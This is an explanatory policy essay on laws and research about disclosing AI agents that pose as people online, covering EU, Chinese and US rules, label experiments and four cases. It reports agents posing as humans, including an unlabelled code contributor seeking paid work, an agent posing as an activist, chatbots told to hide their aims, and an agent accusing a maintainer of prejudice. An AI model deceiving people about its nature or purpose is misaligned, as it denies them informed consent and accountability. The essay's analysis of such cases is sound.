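A voluntary code of practice sets out how companies can meet the duties on generated content. About 190 organisations had signed it by the end of July, according to CADE's *EU transparency code for AI-generated content signed by 190 signatories* (2026). The Commission has judged the code adequate, so signatories can use it to show compliance, while other companies may have to answer more requests for information. The code does not cover Article 50(1), so providers of agents have only the guidelines to help them work out how to disclose.

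National market surveillance authorities do most of the enforcement, and anyone can send them a complaint. The Commission's AI Office handles systems whose provider also built the underlying general-purpose model, as well as AI built into very large platforms or search engines. Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, or whichever is lower for small and medium-sized companies. A company with a turnover of €10 billion could be fined up to €300 million, and a start-up with a turnover of €2 million could be fined up to €60,000.

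The 2026 amendment also lets the AI Office inspect companies, demand access to their systems and order them to keep relevant data. In a case about a disguised agent, it could use these powers to obtain the provider's logs. The AI Office must publish its decisions on violations, including the companies' names and any penalties. Article 50 has applied for only four months, so it is too early to tell from enforcement how strictly authorities will interpret it.

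### Large platforms under the Digital Services Act

Under the AI Act, a platform that only carries other people's AI content is not a deployer and has no duty to label it. The European Commission merely encourages such platforms to preserve the marks that providers add.

The Digital Services Act imposes a broader duty on platforms and search engines that have at least 45 million monthly users in the EU and have been designated by the Commission. Article 34 requires them to assess the systemic risks of their services, including risks to elections and public debate. The assessment must consider deliberate manipulation through inauthentic or automated use, so it covers accounts as well as content. Article 35 requires them to take reasonable and effective measures against those risks.

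These articles don't entitle users to know whether a particular account is an agent. A platform could respond with labels, better detection, limits on automated posting or changes to its recommendations. The European Commission expects the AI Act's machine-readable marks to help platforms find generated content, but the marks help only where a provider has added them.

Platforms must also process reports of illegal content under Article 16. An AI label does not affect whether the content is legal, so a labelled post can still be defamatory.

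The Commission enforces the duties on very large platforms and can fine them up to 6% of worldwide turnover. In December 2025 it fined X €120 million under the Act, partly because users could buy a "verified" checkmark without X meaningfully checking who was behind the account. The case concerned X's own misleading checkmark and did not establish a duty to expose automated accounts.

### China's labels and its rules on human-like AI

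China regulates more of the steps between a model and its readers. The Cyberspace Administration of China's *Measures for Identifying Synthetic Content Generated by Artificial Intelligence* (2025), in effect since 1 September 2025, require a visible label on much synthetic content and a hidden one in the file's metadata. If a service lets users download, copy or export the content, the file must carry the visible label too. A mandatory national standard, described in Inside Privacy's *China releases new labeling requirements for AI-generated content* (2025), sets the technical details.

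The duties extend beyond the service that generates the content. Platforms must check uploaded files for hidden labels and warn readers about content that is, or appears to be, synthetic. Users who publish such content must declare it. A service may give a user a copy without the visible label on request, but it must first explain the user's labelling duty and then keep a record. Nobody may maliciously delete, alter, forge or hide the labels, or offer others tools for doing so, according to Rahmat Lim & Partners' *China further regulates AI-generated content* (2025).

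An operator in China who lets an agent post unlabelled text could therefore break the rules without selling anything or discussing an election. But the duty applies to each piece of content, and doesn't require the account to be labelled as run by software or to show who gave the agent its goal. Hidden labels are also easily lost, because they are stored in a file's metadata, which isn't copied when someone pastes the text into a comment box.

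Caixin Global's *China enforces AI content labeling rules to curb misuse* (2025) reports that companies including DeepSeek, Zhipu AI and Douyin had introduced watermarks, disclaimers or detection tools by the time the measures took effect. Zhipu's chatbot, for example, adds a disclaimer to text that users copy. The authorities also ran a three-month campaign against AI misuse starting in April 2025. This shows that large companies changed their products, but not how much unlabelled content still gets through.

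In April 2026, the Cyberspace Administration and four other government bodies published separate rules on human-like AI (Latham & Watkins, *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services*, 2026). The rules cover services offered to the public in China that imitate human personality, thinking and communication to provide continuous emotional interaction (Jiang, *Top cyberspace regulator to regulate AI services that offer emotional interaction*, 2026). The December 2025 draft included a requirement that providers prominently remind users that they were talking to an AI. Providers have been liable for breaches since the rules took effect on 15 July, according to Duball's *China's regulation on AI companions takes force*.

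These rules cover services that users knowingly open, such as virtual companions. An agent that joins a forum under a human name may imitate a personality just as closely, but the rules probably wouldn't cover it because its operator isn't offering the other members an emotional service.

### Other laws that reach accounts

Some laws apply to a false account only when it is involved in some form of trade. The EU's Unfair Commercial Practices Directive bans businesses from posing as consumers, whether an employee or an agent writes the posts. In the United States, a Federal Trade Commission rule in force since October 2024 bans the sale and purchase of fake followers and views for commercial gain if the buyer or seller knew, or should have known, that they were fake. Utah requires a business that uses generative AI with consumers to disclose this when a consumer clearly asks.

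Laws against unauthorised computer access apply to anyone who runs an agent through a stolen account, as the Fedora contributor said someone had done with his. The thief would be liable even if the agent identified itself as an AI.

China also requires platforms to verify users' real identities before letting them post, although users may display a pseudonym. As with any check at sign-up, the verified person can later connect an agent to the account.

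### An unlabelled agent that submits useful code

Suppose an agent has an account with an ordinary name and an AI-generated portrait on a public code-hosting site. It fixes a bug in a library, and its code is sound. Two maintainers, one living in France and the other in California, ask questions about the fix, and the agent replies without mentioning that it is an AI. It doesn't sell anything or discuss any election.

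California's SB 1001 almost certainly doesn't apply, even though the account is a bot and its operator may well intend to mislead the maintainers about that. There is no sale or vote, and the operator has not deceived anyone about the content, because the code does what the agent says it does. An operator who hopes that a good record will one day lead to paid work has a commercial motive, but it is far removed from the transaction the law describes.

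Article 50(1) of the AI Act fits best because it applies even without harm, a sale or intent. The agent is in a two-way exchange with a person in the EU who has no obvious reason to think it is a machine. Who has broken the law depends on how the operator set up the agent.

| Set-up | Likely position under Article 50(1) |
|---|---|
| A company supplies the agent, and the operator uses it unchanged | The company should have built in disclosure |
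| The operator tells a supplied agent to pose as a person | The company's design may be at fault, and the operator's liability is unclear |
| A hobbyist connects an open model to open agent software | It is unclear whether anyone counts as the provider |
| A person properly reviews and sends every message | No duty to disclose |

The second case is difficult because the duty falls on the provider, but the operator decided to deceive. The provider must ensure that people learn they are dealing with an AI system, whoever deploys it. But the provider is responsible for the system as supplied, and the operator has changed the agent's instructions. An operator who modifies a system and puts it into service under their own name can become a provider. The example in the guidelines is a company that retrains a system on new data. Writing a persona file is a much smaller change, and a court might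 not treat it as creating a new system.

An open-source licence does not exempt a complete AI system from Article 50, but the duty doesn't apply to the makers of separate open-source components, such as a model or a tool, that are not AI systems in themselves. The hobbyist could therefore be the provider, because they assembled the system and put it into service for their own use. The exclusion for personal activity wouldn't help them, since it covers only deployers. They could argue that the Act defines a provider as someone who acts under their own name or trademark, and that this agent runs under an invented name. The Commission's examples of in-house providers are companies and public bodies, so they don't show whether the hobbyist is a provider.

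Under the duties on content, the code itself needs no machine-readable mark, but the pull request's description and the agent's longer replies do if they come from a covered generative system. The portrait may need a visible deepfake label if the operator runs the account professionally, but not if the account is purely a hobby. Someone who submits fixes to improve their job prospects falls somewhere between the two. The label for text on matters of public interest is unlikely to apply to a discussion of one software bug.

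The Digital Services Act is of little help to the maintainers, because its risk duties apply to designated platforms and a single useful contribution is unlikely to count as a systemic risk. China's labelling measures could apply if the operator used a service or platform they cover, but they were designed for text, images, audio, video and virtual scenes, and it is uncertain whether program code counts as text. The rules on human-like AI would not apply, because the agent offers no emotional interaction.

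The French maintainer could complain to a market surveillance authority without having suffered any loss. The authority would then have to identify the system behind the account, perhaps with records from the site or a model provider. But the maintainer would first have to suspect that the contributor was an agent, and they would have little reason to if the code was useful.

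## Which disclosure duties are justified

A disclosure duty helps maintainers most when someone discloses without being asked, because a maintainer who never suspects a contributor will not complain to an authority. Laws and site rules mostly require disclosing only that an account or its content comes from an AI. Other facts can matter more, such as who is responsible for the account and whether the same operator runs other accounts.

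| Duty | Main interest it protects | Who could carry it out |
|---|---|---|
| State that an AI runs the account | Consent to dealing with a machine | Operator, with a default from the provider and a label from the platform |
| Name a responsible operator | Accountability for harm | Operator, to the public or only to the platform |
| Reveal that several accounts share an operator | Honest counting of opinions | Operator, or a platform that finds the link |
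| Answer truthfully when asked | Safety of reviewed work, and consent | Provider through training, and operator |

People who spend an evening teaching a newcomer may do so because they think a person will benefit. A label identifying the newcomer as an AI agent lets them decide whether to continue. The agent's provider can't always notify them directly. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) points out that someone who receives an email from another person's agent may not know an AI is involved. The recipient never sees the provider's website or app, so the label has to be on the account or in the message.

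Naming an operator gives an injured person someone to hold responsible. *How to Count AIs* (2026) argues that people who create or use agents risk liability, and will therefore prefer agents that are hard to trace back to them. If so, voluntary naming will work worst for the riskiest agents. The operator's name need not be public. *The Agentic Web Requires New Normative Infrastructure* (2026) proposes that agents identify themselves to platforms, but that by default they can show that someone has authorised them without naming that person.

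The duty to reveal shared control protects people who judge an idea by how many others support it. Suppose 12 accounts back a proposal and nine oppose it, but one operator runs five of the 12. The proposal then has eight independent supporters and nine opponents. A common tag on the five accounts would reveal the shared control without naming anybody. Labelling them as AI would not, since five different people might each have an agent. The same duty should cover accounts that one person runs by hand, because they distort the count just as much.

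*Disclosure By Design* (2026) argues that a model should say it is an AI whenever someone asks directly, even while playing a role such as a customer support agent. Providers would train this behaviour into the model, so it would not depend on each operator adding a label. A reviewer could use the answer to decide whether to ask for a person who understands the change and will maintain it. But the reviewer has to think to ask, and an operator can retrain an open model to lie.

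### What labels do to persuasion

*Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (Gallegos, Shani and colleagues, 2025) tested whether people resist an argument once they know a machine wrote it. In July 2024, 1,601 Americans read a message by OpenAI's GPT-4o in favour of one of four policies, such as letting colleges pay student athletes. The researchers told some participants that an expert AI model had written it, others that a human policy expert had, and the rest nothing. Participants rated their support for the policy from 0 to 100 before and after reading.

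The messages raised support by 9.74 points on average. This effect differed by 0.11 points between messages with an AI label and messages with no label (95% confidence interval −1.73 to 1.96). Participants had noticed the AI label, since 94.6% of those who saw it believed it. Only older participants were persuaded significantly less by messages labeled as AI-written than by those labeled as human-written.

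The unlabelled group resembles the readers of a disguised agent, because 39% thought a person had written the message and 31% thought an AI had. But the messages relied on evidence and expert endorsement, and Gallegos and colleagues expect a larger penalty for AI messages that sound more personal. An agent posing as a trauma counsellor relies on readers trusting experience it never had, and a label would undermine that claim in a way that it wouldn't undermine a statistic. Other experiments have also found a penalty. *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024) describes one in which people found identical arguments significantly less persuasive when the label attributed them to an AI.

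*Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (Rauchfleisch and Jungherr, 2026) reports a similar test with live conversations. In July 2026, 1,500 British adults talked with a chatbot that argued for one of 60 policies. One group saw no disclosure, another saw a prominent AI label, and a third saw the label plus the chatbot's instructions. These instructions included the position it would argue for and the order to conceal its aim. Support for the chatbot's assigned policy rose by 12.6 points without disclosure, 13.1 with the label and 6.3 with the label and instructions.

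The label probably failed because at least 98% of people in every group already knew they had talked to a chatbot. The experiment therefore doesn't show what would happen if a label identified an agent that people took for a person. It does show that disclosing a chatbot's purpose can matter more than disclosing that it is an AI. In *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026), a study of 2,610 people, a plain AI disclosure likewise did not change how participants saw a flattering chatbot, while explicit warnings about flattery lowered their trust in it.

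None of the four duties would require an operator to publish an agent's instructions. Naming the operator comes closest to revealing them, because readers can often guess why a campaign group is talking to them. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr caution that an operator could misstate its purpose, so they want disclosures of purpose to be binding and open to audit.

These results weaken the claim that AI labels protect people from manipulation, but not the argument from consent. A member of r/changemyview might find a labelled argument just as convincing and still refuse to take part in an experiment. A bot can also remain useful when it is labelled. In *LLM-Based Bot Broadens the Range of Arguments in Online Discussions* (2025), a bot that added missing arguments to a discussion led participants to express a wider range of arguments, and labelling it as AI made no significant difference.

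### What labels do to good work

Honest people may lose some trust by disclosing AI use. University of Arizona's *Disclosing AI use can backfire, research shows* reports 13 experiments by Oliver Schilke and Martin Reimann with more than 5,000 participants, in which people consistently had less trust in those who disclosed using AI. According to University of Arizona's *Being honest about using AI*, trust falls even further when someone else exposes the AI use. An honest person still has a reason to keep quiet if exposure is unlikely. If exposure reduces trust twice as much as disclosure does, staying silent loses less trust on average whenever the chance of exposure is below 50%.

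Software engineers who use AI themselves may not impose this penalty. In *Where AI Use Is Normalized, Author Seniority but Not AI Disclosure Biases*, Butler, Murphy-Hill and colleagues (2026) had 447 Microsoft engineers review the same four pieces of code. For each engineer, the researchers randomly varied whether the code's author was junior or senior and whether the author had used AI. Disclosing AI use changed ratings of the author's competence by −0.03 on a standardised scale (95% confidence interval −0.13 to 0.06). A senior job title raised competence ratings by 0.18.

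Almost all of these engineers (97.8%) used AI to write code. Butler and colleagues contrast them with engineers at a large Chinese technology company, where Gai and colleagues found that reviewers rated AI-assisted authors 9% less competent. That penalty came almost entirely from reviewers who had not adopted AI, so it may shrink as more reviewers use AI. However, Butler and colleagues did not check whether each engineer noticed the disclosure, and it named a human author who had used AI as a tool. A label showing that no person had approved the code might have had a different effect.

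*Plausible Is Not Enough* (2026) asked 239 practitioners about code that an AI had largely written. Most said they initially trusted it less than human code. They cared about the expertise of the person who prompted the AI and valued a clear statement of who owned the change. These are self-reports, but they suggest that reviewers want a responsible person as well as an AI label. Butler and colleagues found that a job title changed how engineers judged identical code, which is a reason not to publish too much about that person.

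### What people infer from a missing label

When some posts have labels, people may start to trust the unlabelled ones more. Pawelczyk, Dimmery and Yan, in *Implied Authenticity Effect?*, showed 877 German Instagram users twelve posts, half with real photographs and half with AI-generated or AI-altered images. In two of the three groups, three of the six AI images had a warning label. An "AI-generated" label lowered belief that the pictured event had happened by 0.27 standard deviations. Labels on some images raised belief in the unlabelled ones by 0.057 standard deviations.

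The second effect is about a fifth of the first, but most feeds contain far more unlabelled posts than labelled ones. Some of the extra belief was warranted, since the increase was statistically significant for the real photographs but smaller and not significant for the unlabelled AI images. *The Unintended Consequences of Labeling AI-Generated Media Online* also found, in two experiments with 11,044 people in total, that partial labelling made unlabelled content seem more authentic.

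Labels can also distract people from whether a claim is true. In *That's another doom I haven't thought about*, Höltervennhoff, Ricker and colleagues (2025) had 1,354 people judge 24 posts that combined true or false claims with human-made or AI-generated images. Participants correctly rejected false claims with AI images 84.9% of the time when the image had a label and 82.1% when it did not. But the groups that saw labels believed more of the false claims with human-made images and fewer of the true claims with AI images. Overall, these groups were slightly worse at telling true claims from false ones.

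These experiments tested labels on images, but the same inference about unlabelled accounts could help a disguised agent. Suppose that 10% of a site's accounts are agents and 80% of those agents have labels. Agents then make up about 2% of the unlabelled accounts, so users are right to suspect those accounts less. The remaining unlabelled agents benefit from that trust, and they are more likely than labelled agents to belong to operators who chose to deceive.

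Partial labelling may also harm honest operators. In experiments with Airbnb profiles, *AI-Mediated Communication* (Jakesch, French and colleagues, 2019) found that people distrusted hosts whose profiles seemed AI-written only when they thought they were seeing a mix of AI-written and human-written profiles. A site should therefore explain that a missing label does not prove the author is human.

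### Deceivers and people who use AI as an aid

The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Cavalier Bot Regulation and the First Amendment's Threat Model* argues that, because bots are hard to identify, labelling laws won't help platforms find and remove malicious ones any faster. This is a good reason not to rely on labels against covert campaigns. But if providers made their agents disclose themselves by default, this would still cover operators who are careless rather than deceitful. A disclosure duty also gives a platform grounds to act against an undisclosed agent without deciding whether its opinions are true, although the platform must still show that the account is run by an agent.

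The duty to answer truthfully also helps because an agent that denies being an AI gives moderators a false statement they can keep, rather than the ambiguous record left by an agent that says nothing about what it is.

Lamo and Calo, the best-known academic critics of broad bot laws, point out in *Regulating Bot Speech* (2019) that many harms come from bots in large numbers. A thousand labelled bots can still make a politician look popular or flood a discussion. Their point counts against relying on an AI label, but it supports a duty to reveal shared control, which would let a site count those thousand accounts as one participant.

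A broad labelling duty would also burden people who use AI to translate or correct their own writing. Butler and colleagues note that Schilke and Reimann found that disclosing AI use reduced trust even when people used it only for proofreading. Someone writing in a second language could therefore lose credibility for fixing their grammar. The duty should instead depend on whether a person approves each message, which would exempt people who review and send their own posts.

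The line between AI-assisted and AI-authored work is clearer to the operator than to anyone else. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) notes that people can mix generation, editing and checking so closely that reviewers struggle to tell the two kinds of code apart. A site that used a text detector to enforce the disclosure duty would accuse people whom the exemption for AI-assisted work protects.

### Anonymous speakers and American free-speech law

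A politician could use a bot disclosure law to unmask a critic who has done nothing wrong. Lamo and Calo imagine an eccentric Twitter account that keeps criticising a local politician. The politician tells a prosecutor that the account is an undisclosed bot. If a person runs it, they may have to reveal their identity to prove that they are human.

The US Supreme Court has protected anonymous speech in several cases. In *Talley v. California* (1960), it struck down a rule that handbills must carry the name and address of whoever issued them. In *McIntyre v. Ohio Elections Commission* (1995), it struck down a similar rule for campaign leaflets. A law that made every operator publish their name would face the same objection, and would endanger dissidents who use agents to criticize a government.

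Giving the name only to the platform reduces this danger, but a government could still demand the name or a thief could steal it. *Accountable yet Anonymous AI Agents* (2026) examines a Chinese national identity system for agents that tries to hide the operator's identity from every business and reveal it only to a lawful authority following due process. That protects operators from companies and strangers, but does little for someone who mainly fears the authority.

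Public naming is hard to justify as a general rule. There is a better case for requiring that the platform know whom to contact about an agent that asks for powers that could harm others, such as permission to approve code. Lamo and Calo also suggest letting a platform or third party confirm that a human runs an account, and penalising people who falsely report someone as a bot to silence them. Personhood credentials could provide that confirmation, but the law would have to require prosecutors to accept it.

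The First Amendment also limits the government's power to make people speak. Sokhansanj and Arnold (2026), in *First Amendment Questions for AI Transparency Laws*, describe three tests that courts use:

- *Strict scrutiny* is the default when a law dictates what someone must say. The law must be narrowly tailored to a compelling interest, and few laws pass.
- The *Central Hudson* test applies to commercial speech. The law must directly advance a substantial interest and be no more extensive than necessary.
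- The *Zauderer* test is the easiest to pass. It covers factual, uncontroversial disclosures in commercial speech that are reasonably related to a substantial interest and not unduly burdensome.

A disclosure law is easier to defend when the required statement is a plain fact, such as "An AI runs this account." It is also easier to defend when the speech is commercial, but that is harder to establish. A company's notice about an agent it sells is probably commercial, but a hobbyist's agent arguing about taxes is not proposing a sale. Requiring providers to build truthful answers into their products may therefore be easier to defend than requiring disclosure from everyone who posts with an agent.

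Recent rulings make the outcome uncertain. In March 2026, a federal judge refused to block a California law requiring AI developers to summarise their training data. The judge treated the summaries as commercial speech but applied *Central Hudson* instead of *Zauderer*, and said the challenger, xAI, might still win. In *NetChoice v. Weiser*, a court rejected Colorado's required warnings about social media use by minors. *Colorado's Mandatory Social Media "Warning Labels" Are Unconstitutional* (Goldman, 2025) reports that the court did not consider the warnings commercial speech and so did not apply *Zauderer*. The court also found that the law would make every covered platform convey the state's belief about a risk.

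Courts have also ruled against laws on AI and political content. *Babylon Bee 1, California 0* (Lyons, 2025) describes a decision striking down California's ban on materially deceptive AI audio and video about elections. *Court Blocks Hawaii Law Forcing "Fake" Labels on Satire* (2026), from the advocacy group Standing for Freedom Center, reports a similar ruling against a Hawaii law. Those laws concerned whether content was deceptive or fake, while a bot label concerns who is speaking, so the rulings don't settle whether a law requiring bot labels would survive in court.

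Lamo and Calo accept that a state could justify requiring sales bots and election campaign bots to disclose that they are bots, if it tied each rule to a specific harm. They doubt that any interest could justify a rule for all bots, which would also cover art such as @MagicRealismBot, a Twitter account that invites readers to wonder whether a person is behind it. They also warn that labelling every bot would make it easy for platforms and foreign governments to block them all, including those that criticise a government.

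Not all defenders of disclosure reject these concerns. Weaver (2018), in *Everything Is Not Terminator*, reads the First Amendment literally for speech by AI, yet supported California's bot bill while calling for a better version. *I Smell a Bot* recommends expanding the commercial part of the law so that the law no longer appears to target political speech.

A duty to answer truthfully when asked whether an account is a bot avoids much of the conflict. It doesn't create a public list of bots to block, and an ambiguous art account would lose its mystery only for people who asked. Platforms can go further through their own terms, because the First Amendment restricts the government, not private companies.

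### Judging the work alone

Some people think reviewers should ignore who or what wrote a contribution. Willison (2026) recounts how the agent that matplotlib turned away made a version of this argument when it accused the maintainer of prejudice. The argument is stronger than that example suggests, because working code is just as useful whoever wrote it, and engineers in a study by Butler and colleagues rated the same code as less readable and less secure when they thought a junior colleague had written it.

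Reviewing a contribution takes up volunteers' time. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* says the main question is whether generated work comes with independent evidence that it is sound or leaves human reviewers to work that out. A task may also have a purpose beyond producing code. Willison notes that the matplotlib task was labeled "Good first issue", which projects use for tasks suited to newcomers. An agent that completes such a task improves the software but takes away a person's chance to learn.

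Good work also earns an account a reputation. Apostol reports in *AI Agent Targets OSS Maintainers with Autonomous Pull Requests, Bypassing Human Detection* that the Kai Gritun account cited its accepted changes as proof of competence when it emailed maintainers to look for paid work. The quality of the code alone may be enough to decide on a small fix that a reviewer can fully check, but it isn't enough to decide whether to give the contributor more authority or whether a second account's approval is independent. A project could have reviewers judge the code before they see who submitted it, then consider disclosure when deciding whether to trust the account.

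### The duties in four cases

The table applies each duty to a case and assumes that someone carries it out.

| Case | AI label | Named operator | Shared control | Truthful answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unlabelled code contributor | Maintainers know before accepting code | Someone can answer for the changes | Nothing to reveal for one account | Helps if a maintainer asks |
| Hijacked account | Reveals the agent, but a thief has no reason to add it | The platform's record points to the victim | Could link the account to the thief's others | Could expose the agent without the thief's help |
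| Undisclosed research study | Ends the deception and probably the study | Moderators can contact the university | Shows that one team runs all the accounts | Helps members who ask |
| Covert political network | Shows automation but not purpose | Reveals the sponsor | Reveals the false appearance of agreement | Helps where the operator can't override it |

An AI label would have made the most difference in the case of Kai Gritun, whose profile had none. Kai Gritun's emails disclosed that it was an agent, so its operator may have been willing to label the profile if GitHub had required it. Maintainers could then have accepted the code, refused it or asked who would maintain it. GitHub could enforce a labelling duty by asking an account's owner, after a complaint, how the account works. If the owner lied, GitHub would need other evidence.

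A disclosure duty on contributors could do little about the Fedora agent, because whoever stole the account would ignore it. It's FOSS observes that Fedora's policy on AI-assisted work could not apply to a stolen account. A record of the responsible operator could even mislead investigators by naming the account's real owner. A model built to answer truthfully about what it is could have helped, since the agent might have admitted it was an AI to any colleague who asked. The project would still have needed to notice something odd and secure the account.

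A labelling duty that exempts comments approved by a human might not have covered the Zurich study, because the researchers said they checked every comment by hand. They could also have withheld any comment that identified its author as an AI, so a duty to answer truthfully must bind operators as well as models. If Reddit had been told in advance that one team ran all the accounts, it could have consulted the moderators before the experiment began. Such a duty to disclose is easier to enforce against a university than against an anonymous operator, because the university's ethics commission can make disclosure a condition of approval.

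Revealing that the accounts in a covert political network share an operator would do the most to expose the deception, but the operator has strong reason to refuse. The platform must therefore find the links itself and publish them, as Meta does in its takedown reports. Naming the sponsor also requires an investigation, since an operator who invents a research centre can also invent a person to answer for it. A duty to answer truthfully could have exposed the agent that posed as an Iranian activist, if one of his contacts had asked and no reviewer had removed the reply. That duty would offer little protection against an operator like IntelEye, because it used a free model that users can modify.
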